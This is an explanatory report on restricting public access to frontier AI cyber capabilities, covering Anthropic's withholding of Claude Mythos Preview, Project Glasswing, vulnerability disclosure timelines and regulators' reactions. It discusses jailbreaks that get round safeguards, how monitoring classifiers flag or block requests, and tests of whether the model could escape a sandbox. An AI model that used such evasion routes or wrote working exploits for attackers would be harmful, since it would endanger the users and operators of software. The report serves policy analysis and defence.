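# Public access to dangerous AI capabilities and the comparison with weapons proliferation

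## What dangerous AI capabilities are and how access to them is limited

A dangerous AI capability is something an AI model can do that could help a person cause serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or producing a toxic chemical. Most are dual-use, meaning they also have legitimate uses. The worry is mostly about frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at their time. California's law on such models requires large developers to assess risks including cyberattacks, models evading human control, and the development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to the law firm CMS's briefing *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

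The developer of such a model can add safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. It can also limit who uses the model. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, did this in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Whether such a restriction helps depends a good deal on how people find and fix these flaws.

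### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a program's security, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. A vulnerability is called a zero-day as long as the people who could fix it don't know about it. Normally someone discovers the flaw and reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who write a patch that users then install.

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, describe one flaw that went through this process. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 4.6 search the source code of the Firefox web browser. After twenty minutes, the model reported a memory error in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. One researcher reproduced the error on a separate machine, two colleagues checked it again, and the team sent a report with a proposed patch to Mozilla,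 the organisation behind Firefox. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla asked the team to send the rest in bulk. In two weeks, the work uncovered 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025.

When Anthropic's AI flagged security flaws in Mozilla's browser, Mozilla pulled in several engineering teams and treated the influx of reports as something like an emergency, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). It fixed most of the flaws in the browser's next version. Many open-source projects have only a handful of maintainers and could not have done the same.

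Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it later. The finder sets a deadline so that the maintainer can't delay a fix indefinitely. Once a patch exists, the finder usually waits before publishing the technical details. Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, sets that wait at 30 days and shortens the deadline for a fix to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

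The wait exists because a patch protects only the people who install it, and it also lets anyone find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) describes a related precaution, which is to keep records of fixed security bugs closed until most users have received the update. A flaw that is public but not yet widely patched is called an N-day, and it can be as useful to an attacker as a zero-day.

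A flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs many of the world's servers, shows how quickly attackers can exploit a vulnerability once it is public. A researcher at the security firm Theori found the flaw with the help of an AI tool, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel...* reported. It had been in the code since 2017. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), the researcher reported it on 23 March 2026, the Linux developers committed a fix on 1 April, and the details became public on 29 April. Someone published a working exploit within 24 hours, and by 30 April there were reports of real attacks. The trade publication CyberScoop wrote that the major versions of Linux had issued patches before the disclosure, but Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* found that some had not. Either way, many machines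 were still exposed four weeks after the fix.

Slow patching is not unusual. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before, and the median fix took 43 days, according to Verizon's annual report. CyberScoop reported that officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, cited these figures in June 2026 when the agency ordered other federal agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days. At one large agency that CISA studied, the three-day limit applied to only about 1% of vulnerabilities, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

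### How AI changes the timetable

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in other companies' software, used to allow 90 days for a fix and 30 more for users to install it before publishing a flaw's details. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced the end of the extra 30 days. Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details gives users "a false sense of secrecy". The 90 days will shrink to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Project Zero is shortening the deadline in steps because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers and might lead some vendors to give up on the deadlines.

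Anthropic is cutting its own disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 2027. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the reason that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone else running another model. Anthropic still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing the details, a delay Silvanovich considers pointless. The disagreement is partly about how many attackers have a model good enough to work out the flaw from the patch, and one purpose of access restrictions is to keep that number low.

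Faster discovery also moves the bottleneck from finding flaws to reviewing and fixing them. On its public dashboard, Anthropic counted 37,966 candidate flaws that its models had found in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, more than half of them without that outside review, and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Patches take time, so the last figure lags behind the others, but the delay is still plainly in the human work. Pesoli and Errico (2026) predicted this in May in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, arguing that candidate flaws would become easy to find and maintainers' time for review and release would become scarce. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the same idea mathematically, with flaws joining a queue for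 repair. If they arrive faster than staff can clear them, finding more does little for security by itself.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It examines the companies that got Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for chosen partners, and compares how long they and other vendors took to release fixes for flaws reported through an independent channel, the Zero Day Initiative. The Glasswing companies did not slow down, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. According to the study, a backlog could still exist among flaws that nobody has disclosed yet. The two findings are compatible, since Glasswing's members include some of the biggest technology firms, while the dashboard covers open-source projects, many of them run by a few people.

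### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

To fix a flaw, someone has to know where it is and be sure it's real. Mozilla's engineers told Anthropic that they trusted reports that came with a minimal test case, a detailed proof of concept and a candidate patch. The first two would also help an attacker.

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit for it. After the Firefox search, Ben Asher and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found and asked it to write an attack for each. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits, which ran only in a test version of the browser from which the researchers had removed important protections. In March 2026, they concluded that defenders had the advantage but doubted that it would last. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days and written many of the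 exploits for them without human steering. More than 99% of the flaws it had found had no patch yet.

The speed of that change is one reason why cyber capability has dominated the debate in 2026. According to CMS, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recalled that the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks two years earlier. AI is also unusually well suited to software, because a model can run an attack, check whether it worked, and try again within seconds. Defenders want the same models, and a company that withholds one from criminals also withholds it from thousands of the people who maintain the software under attack. Any restriction therefore starts an argument about who should have access.

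A model can offer information and advice about biological and chemical weapons, but someone who wants to make one still has to obtain physical materials and do laboratory work, which takes practical skill that written instructions convey badly. A cyberattack has no such obstacles, since a model can write and run it by itself. However, defending against biological and chemical attacks is much slower than defending against cyberattacks. Mozilla can send a fix to hundreds of millions of browsers in days, whereas a vaccine or treatment can take months or years to develop, test and manufacture, and for some agents there may be none. Wide access therefore helps defenders less in the short run, which makes the argument for giving more of them access weaker than it is for software.

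### The range of access

Access to a model is a matter of degree. The table runs from the tightest arrangement to the loosest.

| Arrangement | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | All use, if it keeps good records | Yes |
| Government testing | Evaluators at a public body, often before release | Use on its own servers, though the testers may want privacy | Yes, while the model stays on its servers |
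| Chosen partners | Organisations that the developer picks | Partners' requests, within the limits of the contract | Yes, partner by partner |
| Trusted access | Users who pass checks of identity, purpose or security | Requests, with a known person or organisation behind each | Yes, user by user |
| Public access with safeguards | Almost anyone with an account | Requests, often with little idea of who is sending them | Yes, though a banned user may return under another name |
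| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing, once the model runs on someone else's computer | No |

Restricted access usually means that a model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers, and only chosen partners or users who pass a check (trusted access) may send it requests. Project Glasswing is an example of access for chosen partners. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, an example of trusted access, security professionals can apply to have Claude's safeguards adjusted so that they don't block legitimate defensive work. Passing a check may therefore give a user looser safeguards on a model that everyone else can use too.

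Public access relies on safeguards more than other kinds of access do, because the developer has given up most of its control over who uses the model. These safeguards are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer despite them. A narrow jailbreak works on few harmful tasks and a universal one works on many, so how serious a problem a release creates depends on which kind people find.

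The idea of limiting access in this way predates current models. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers treat AI software as a tool that people can use remotely, as well as information to share. Users send requests to a cloud service and never hold the model, so the developer can restrict what the model does and users can't alter it to remove the restrictions. Shevlane saw early examples of this among AI developers at the time, but thought that both the services and the institutions around them needed much more work.

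None of these limits apply to open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a safer version later, but people can keep using the copies they already have. If the model runs on the developer's server instead, the developer can cut off a user's access, but the user keeps whatever the model has already found.

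### Three things that can spread

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon or dangerous capability to more states, groups or people. The word is most familiar from nuclear policy, where it means the spread of bombs and of the materials and know-how for making them. With AI, it can mean the spread of a model's parameters, the ability to use the model, or the knowledge of how to build one. People who argue about access often mean different things by the word.

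A model's parameters are stored in a file, so they can spread by copying. The developer may publish them or someone may steal them, and a stolen copy is as hard to recall as a published one. Even a developer that keeps a model for internal use needs good security to prevent theft.

When people use a model through accounts, its use can spread to millions of them without any copy leaving the developer's servers, and the developer can still block future requests. Nearly all the arrangements in the table control use.

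Knowledge of how to build AI models spreads through published research, staff who change jobs, and news that something is possible. Turning that knowledge into a model takes money and many chips, which slows people down. But checking the identities of one company's customers doesn't stop another company from training its own model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CMS noted fears that open-weight models could reach similar abilities within six months. The time between one developer reaching a capability and others matching it is called the diffusion lag, and it limits what restricting access can achieve.

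### Marginal risk

The harm that releasing a model adds depends on what people could already do without it. This added harm is called marginal risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals would break into 100 hospitals this year with their existing tools, but a developer releases a new model and the number rises to 130. The marginal risk of the release is 30 break-ins, though counting every attack in which criminals used the model could give a much higher figure. If criminals could already have broken into 125 hospitals using a free open-weight model of similar skill, the release adds only 5. If, in the original case, the hospitals' software suppliers also use the new model and prevent 40 of the 130 break-ins, the total falls to 90, which is 10 fewer than without the release.

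How much risk an open model adds depends on what it is compared with, and people choose different baselines. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) cites a policy brief that recommends comparing open models with either closed models or older technology, and these two comparisons can give very different results. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a procedure. An analyst specifies the threat, including who the attacker is, then works out how much of that risk and what defences exist without the open model. The analyst then gathers evidence of how much risk the model adds, judges how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this procedure to earlier studies of cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse, and found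 too little research to say how much risk open models added. They thought past studies often disagreed because each had covered only some of the steps.

The paper predates Mythos Preview by two years, and the Firefox and Glasswing results provide some of the evidence on cybersecurity that it found missing. Estimates of marginal risk also go out of date quickly, because once a comparable model is free to download, the added risk of releasing the original drops, and so does the benefit of withholding it.

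## Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, about 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, for defensive security work only. Anthropic's staff had begun using an early version on 24 February, after the company spent 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage its internal systems. Anthropic had never required such a review before.

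Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview voluntarily, largely because of its skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, the decision did not follow from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about assessing and limiting the risks of its models. The risk assessment under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk was still low. Nobody had set out to train the hacking skill, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes as a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If that is right, any developer that builds a model that is better at programming should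 expect it to be better at hacking too.

### What the tests found

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated the model separately in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and later evaluated a newer version in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. After the launch, academics published two harder tests of exploit writing, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's results on both.

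| Test | Task | Attempts | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35 puzzles from hacking competitions | 10 per puzzle | 100% | Too easy to separate the best models |
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws from a description | 1 per flaw | 83% | Claude Opus 4.6: 67% |
| Firefox 147 | Write a working exploit, starting from known crashes | 250 | 181 exploits (72%) | Opus 4.6: 2 in several hundred attempts in March |
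| ExploitBench | Write full exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 3 per flaw in each of two set-ups | 21 flaws (51%) | No other model managed one in the same set-ups |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known flaws in widely used software | Up to two hours per flaw | 157 flaws (17%) | Opus 4.6: 15 flaws |
| AISI expert puzzles | Break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag" | 5 runs on average | 73% | No model could do any before April 2025 |
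| AISI "The Last Ones" | 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 10 per version | 3 of 10; newer version 6 of 10 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| AISI "Cooling Tower" | Attack on a simulated industrial system | 10 in the retest | Failed; newer version 3 of 10 | No other model has finished it |

The Firefox figure is the most dramatic and needs the most careful reading. Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and reran the test, Mythos Preview still beat its predecessors. In all, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. As in March, the test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hostile web page away from the rest of the computer, so none of the 181 exploits would by itself have taken over an ordinary user's machine. Carlini and colleagues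 report one exploit, against an unnamed browser, that got past such barriers by combining four flaws.

Carlini and colleagues put more weight on flaws nobody had found before, because a model may remember published exploits for some of the known ones. The oldest of these that the model found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a serious exploit and had a working one the next morning. This anecdote comes with no success rate, but it is directly relevant to the case for withholding the model, because a tool that replaces expertise adds more danger than one that only saves experts time.

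AISI's tests on two simulated networks more closely resemble a real break-in. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete one of them, The Last Ones. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the other, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. That version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

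Both networks are easier to attack than a well-run company's. Nobody defends them, the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, but declined to say whether it could beat good defences. Another group of outside testers, whom Anthropic does not name, found that the model could not break out of a properly configured and fully patched sandbox by any new method. In AISI's tests, however, the model's results were still improving when it reached the computing limit, so an attacker with more money might get further.

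In June, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on how large a jump the model was, separating writing exploits from finding flaws. On an index built from about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had called the two models equal, which Epoch attributes partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one partners received.

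Epoch was less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded more than three times as many serious vulnerabilities as their 2025 average, but Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on finding them, and older models with the same budget might have found many of them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch thinks the model's advantage in this area lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

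This supports Anthropic's decision, though for a different reason than the one in headlines about thousands of zero-days. The clearest advance was in turning a flaw into an attack, which Cheng and colleagues name as one of the main reasons for the restriction.

### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic chose which organisations could use the model. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners besides Anthropic: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; Cisco, which makes network equipment; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others, which it described only as organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. The aim was to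 protect many people by giving access to a small number of organisations, since one fix in Windows or Linux helps everyone who installs it.

Partners could search their own code and open-source software for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure the devices on their networks, and stage trial attacks. The terms limited use to cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the chunks of text a model processes). It asked partners to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

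Anthropic gave much less to open-source groups. It donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two security initiatives, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Maintainers who wanted access to the model could apply through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source.

Anthropic guarded against misuse by vetting partners and using classifiers, small detectors that monitor the model's activity. The classifiers sort requests into three groups: work that is almost never innocent, such as building a computer worm; work with some innocent uses but high potential for harm, such as writing exploits; and work that is usually innocent, such as looking for vulnerabilities. For Glasswing partners, the classifiers flagged requests but did not block any, because blocking exploit work would have defeated the purpose of giving partners access. Anthropic could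 investigate a partner that misused the model, but the classifiers would not stop the misuse as it happened. For a general release, the company planned to block all of the first group and most of the second.

### The argument for a head start

Anthropic restricted the model to give defenders time, and never argued that it could keep these abilities from attackers permanently. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

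Carlini and colleagues are optimistic about the longer run because of what happened with fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of random inputs to software and watch for crashes. When fuzzers came into wide use, people worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws, and attackers did. Fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to go the same way, because defenders can eventually run them on new code before anyone uses it. Before then, they expect a difficult period in which attackers could have the advantage if developers release models carelessly. Existing software is full of old flaws, and an attacker needs only one, while defenders have to find and fix a great many and then distribute the patches.

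The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that giving the model to anyone with a credit card would give attackers zero-day exploits for nearly all the software on Earth. He compared Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. He thought OpenAI had acted out of general caution about something it did not understand, whereas Anthropic could point to a specific danger.

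A head start helps only if defenders turn it into patches. Here Anthropic's own figures are mixed.

### Found, confirmed and patched

On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the project's first weeks. Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

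The figure of ten thousand is easy to confuse with the results of Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which appeared in the same update. Anthropic gave figures for each stage only for the scan.

| High- or critical-severity flaws, 22 May 2026 | Project Glasswing partners | Anthropic's open-source scan |
|---|---|---|
| Found | More than 10,000 | 6,202, by the model's own estimate |
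| Reviewed by people | No total published | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | No total published | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and this severe | No total published | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | Mostly partners' own code | 530 |
| Patched | No total published | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that Anthropic sent without a human check because the maintainers asked for them, so they are not a subset of the 1,094. Maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the 530. Anthropic gave three reasons: most reports were still within the 90 days it allows for a fix, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

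More time has helped, but patching has not caught up with reporting. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws of all severities and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, those totals had grown to 5,087 and 629. The patched share had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The November count came close to the earliest date by which Anthropic had expected comparable models to be widely available. In open-source software, the head start has so far produced far more reported flaws than known patches. Anthropic's May update gave no patch total for the partners, so it doesn't show whether they patched a larger share of the flaws in their own code.

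The model's severity ratings also tend to fall when people check them. In April, contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of cases. Of the flaws the model had rated high or critical in the May figures, reviewers confirmed 62% as both real and that severe. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings rated by both the model and the maintainers. The model put 91.5% of them in the top two classes, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. These figures come from different samples, so the decline is not a clean trend. Still, maintainers are likely to know which flaws in their programs an attacker could actually reach, so the figure of ten thousand may be somewhat inflated if partners relied on the model's ratings.

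### Checking the claims from outside

In April the public had to take much of what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview on trust, because the company kept the details of unpatched flaws private. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some claims hard to verify. Anthropic also stood to gain from a reputation for having the most powerful model, which led some critics to accuse it of using fear as marketing.

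Anthropic responded by publishing a cryptographic hash of each of several hidden reports. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can recover the document from its hash, and in practice nobody can produce a different document with the same hash. When Anthropic later releases a report, anyone can compute its hash and check that Anthropic had that exact text in April. Until then, the hash proves very little, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden files could be empty.

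Early public records didn't help much. In April the security firm VulnCheck counted 40 entries in the standard public register of vulnerabilities that credited Anthropic's researchers, and just one that named Glasswing. The count was made only days into the programme, and a company that fixes its own code doesn't have to credit the tool it used. Garrity, who works at VulnCheck, checked again about five months after the launch and found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202. The lists of public advisories didn't match each other either.

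Anthropic's public lists are shorter than its totals partly because it keeps the identifiers of many flaws private until their disclosure deadline has passed. The totals also contained errors. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three totals fell between October and November, mostly because many of the reported findings turned out to be duplicates of each other.

None of this undermines the main claim about exploits. AISI, which is not part of Anthropic, ran its own tests, and the academic study ExploitBench checked the transcripts behind its results. VulnCheck itself, which has a commercial interest because it sells vulnerability data, calls tools like Claude incredibly valuable for finding flaws. The objection is much stronger against the totals, the figures most people heard about.

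### Choosing who gets in

Anthropic, a private company, decided which firms could use the best security tool available. All eleven named launch partners were American. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to the model through their cloud services. Two others, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their rivals outside the programme could not use the model. Companies ordinarily choose their customers, but Anthropic had described the model as a matter of national security.

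Anthropic defended its selection by saying it chose partners by how many people depended on their software. For most of the organisations it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The April announcement also suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might be better suited to run the work in the long term. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger Cyber Verification Program. This made admission somewhat more open, since security teams apply for one of three levels of access, but Anthropic still judges the applications.

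Smaller maintainers complained that many of them received Mythos Preview's reports without access to the model. They had to fix the flaws in their code urgently, while large partners could use the model to write patches as well as to find problems. Four million dollars in donations, spread across thousands of projects, would not pay for much extra help.

Anthropic replied that the public models were already good enough to be useful. Carlini and colleagues thought that projects new to AI bug-finding could probably find hundreds of flaws with Opus 4.6. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on the public model Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Epoch's review partly supports Anthropic's position, since it found that the gap between Mythos Preview and earlier models was small or uncertain for discovery. The excluded maintainers mainly lacked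 the model's ability to prove that a flaw was real by exploiting it. That is a considerable loss for a volunteer with many dubious reports to check, but it is also the ability Anthropic least wanted to release widely.

### The White House and the June expansion

Anthropic planned to widen access within weeks of the launch, but the Trump administration objected. On 29 April an official told Bloomberg that the White House opposed adding about 70 companies and organisations (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The addition would have brought the total with access to around 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

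Officials cited security and computing power. The security concern had a concrete basis, as a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to the model on the day it was announced. According to the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, officials also feared that Anthropic could not serve more users without slowing down the government's own use. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint".

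The government was in an awkward position because it was ruling on who could have access to Mythos Preview while seeking access itself. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described White House negotiations to use the model in federal agencies, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. On 10 June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology chiefs at federal agencies still had no clear direction on how to get the model or use it.

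By then Anthropic had already made a larger expansion of the programme than the one the White House had opposed. On 2 June it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) credits the expansion to several weeks of work with partners, maintainers and the US government, but does not explain how the April objection was settled. The new group included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had largely lacked. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

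Even 200 organisations were a tiny fraction of those with software to defend. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. To reach them, it would have to release a model of this class to the public, but on 2 June it said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had good enough safeguards to do so. Later that month it released Fable 5, a public version with cyber safeguards. By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies got new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

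## How banks and financial regulators responded to Mythos

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several large banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The chief executives of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo came. OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks* adds that they were already in Washington for an industry group's board meeting, and that JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend.

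Unnamed people gave the first accounts of the meeting, but Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed it on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). A legal commentary, the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, describes it as a private briefing for five systemically important banks, whose failure could bring down others. The meeting imposed no requirements.

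The following week, finance ministers and central bankers came to Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The day before the meetings began, the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said the global monetary system was not prepared for AI's growing risks, according to AFP's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), called Anthropic a responsible company but said of Mythos that "if it falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). The war in the Middle East was still the main subject, and officials had far more questions than answers about Mythos, according to The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global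 finance elite* (2026).

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Weeks earlier, the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) had concluded that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system. That judgement was about how banks used AI, but Mythos raised the separate problem of what attackers could do with it.

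On 22 April, however, an industry group convened by the Bank of England declared that UK finance was "prepared" for Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). It is hard to see how either this group or Georgieva could have known, since the model had been announced only two weeks earlier and very few banks had tried it.

### How a software flaw could become a bank run

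Finance officials reacted quickly because banks depend on the same technology and on each other. Researchers at the Federal Reserve found in 2025 that nearly all major US financial institutions get many critical services from the same cloud and security companies. One serious flaw in such a service can expose dozens of banks at once. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, quoted the researchers' finding in a letter to Bessent in June 2026.

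Banks also run old systems alongside modern ones, as The Paypers pointed out, and the makers of some old programs no longer issue patches. Banks have to test any patch before installing it, because a faulty patch can stop payments just as an attack can. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, said in the *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) that AI can now write an exploit in minutes or hours, a task that used to take experts days or weeks. It added that if too many critical patches arrive in a short time, a bank must either stay exposed while it tests them or test less and risk an outage.

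Suppose an attacker finds a flaw in payment software used by twelve banks and locks them all out of it on the same morning. The twelve can't send payments, so banks expecting the money run short of cash and have to borrow. Customers of the twelve can't reach their accounts. Customers of other banks don't know which software their own bank uses, and some move their money out while they still can.

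The technical problem becomes a financial one if enough customers withdraw their money. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash and has lent or invested the rest, so it must then sell investments quickly. When many banks sell the same assets at once, prices fall, and banks that weren't attacked lose money too. Lenders then doubt that those banks are solvent and stop lending to them. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) lists the same elements: payment disruptions, strains on funding, forced sales and loss of confidence.

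The evidence for the start of this chain is much stronger than for the end. Shared suppliers and slow patching are well documented. A run would depend on how long the outage lasted and whether people believed their money was safe, and the IMF describes one only as something that could happen. Bailey (2026) also gave reasons to doubt the attack itself in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, addressed to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Like AISI, he did not take success in simulations as proof that a model could beat good defences. He said the best models still struggle to work persistently and covertly in real conditions and are expensive to use at scale. The IMF adds that closed, specialised banking software is harder to attack than open-source programs, though it expects that protection to erode quickly.

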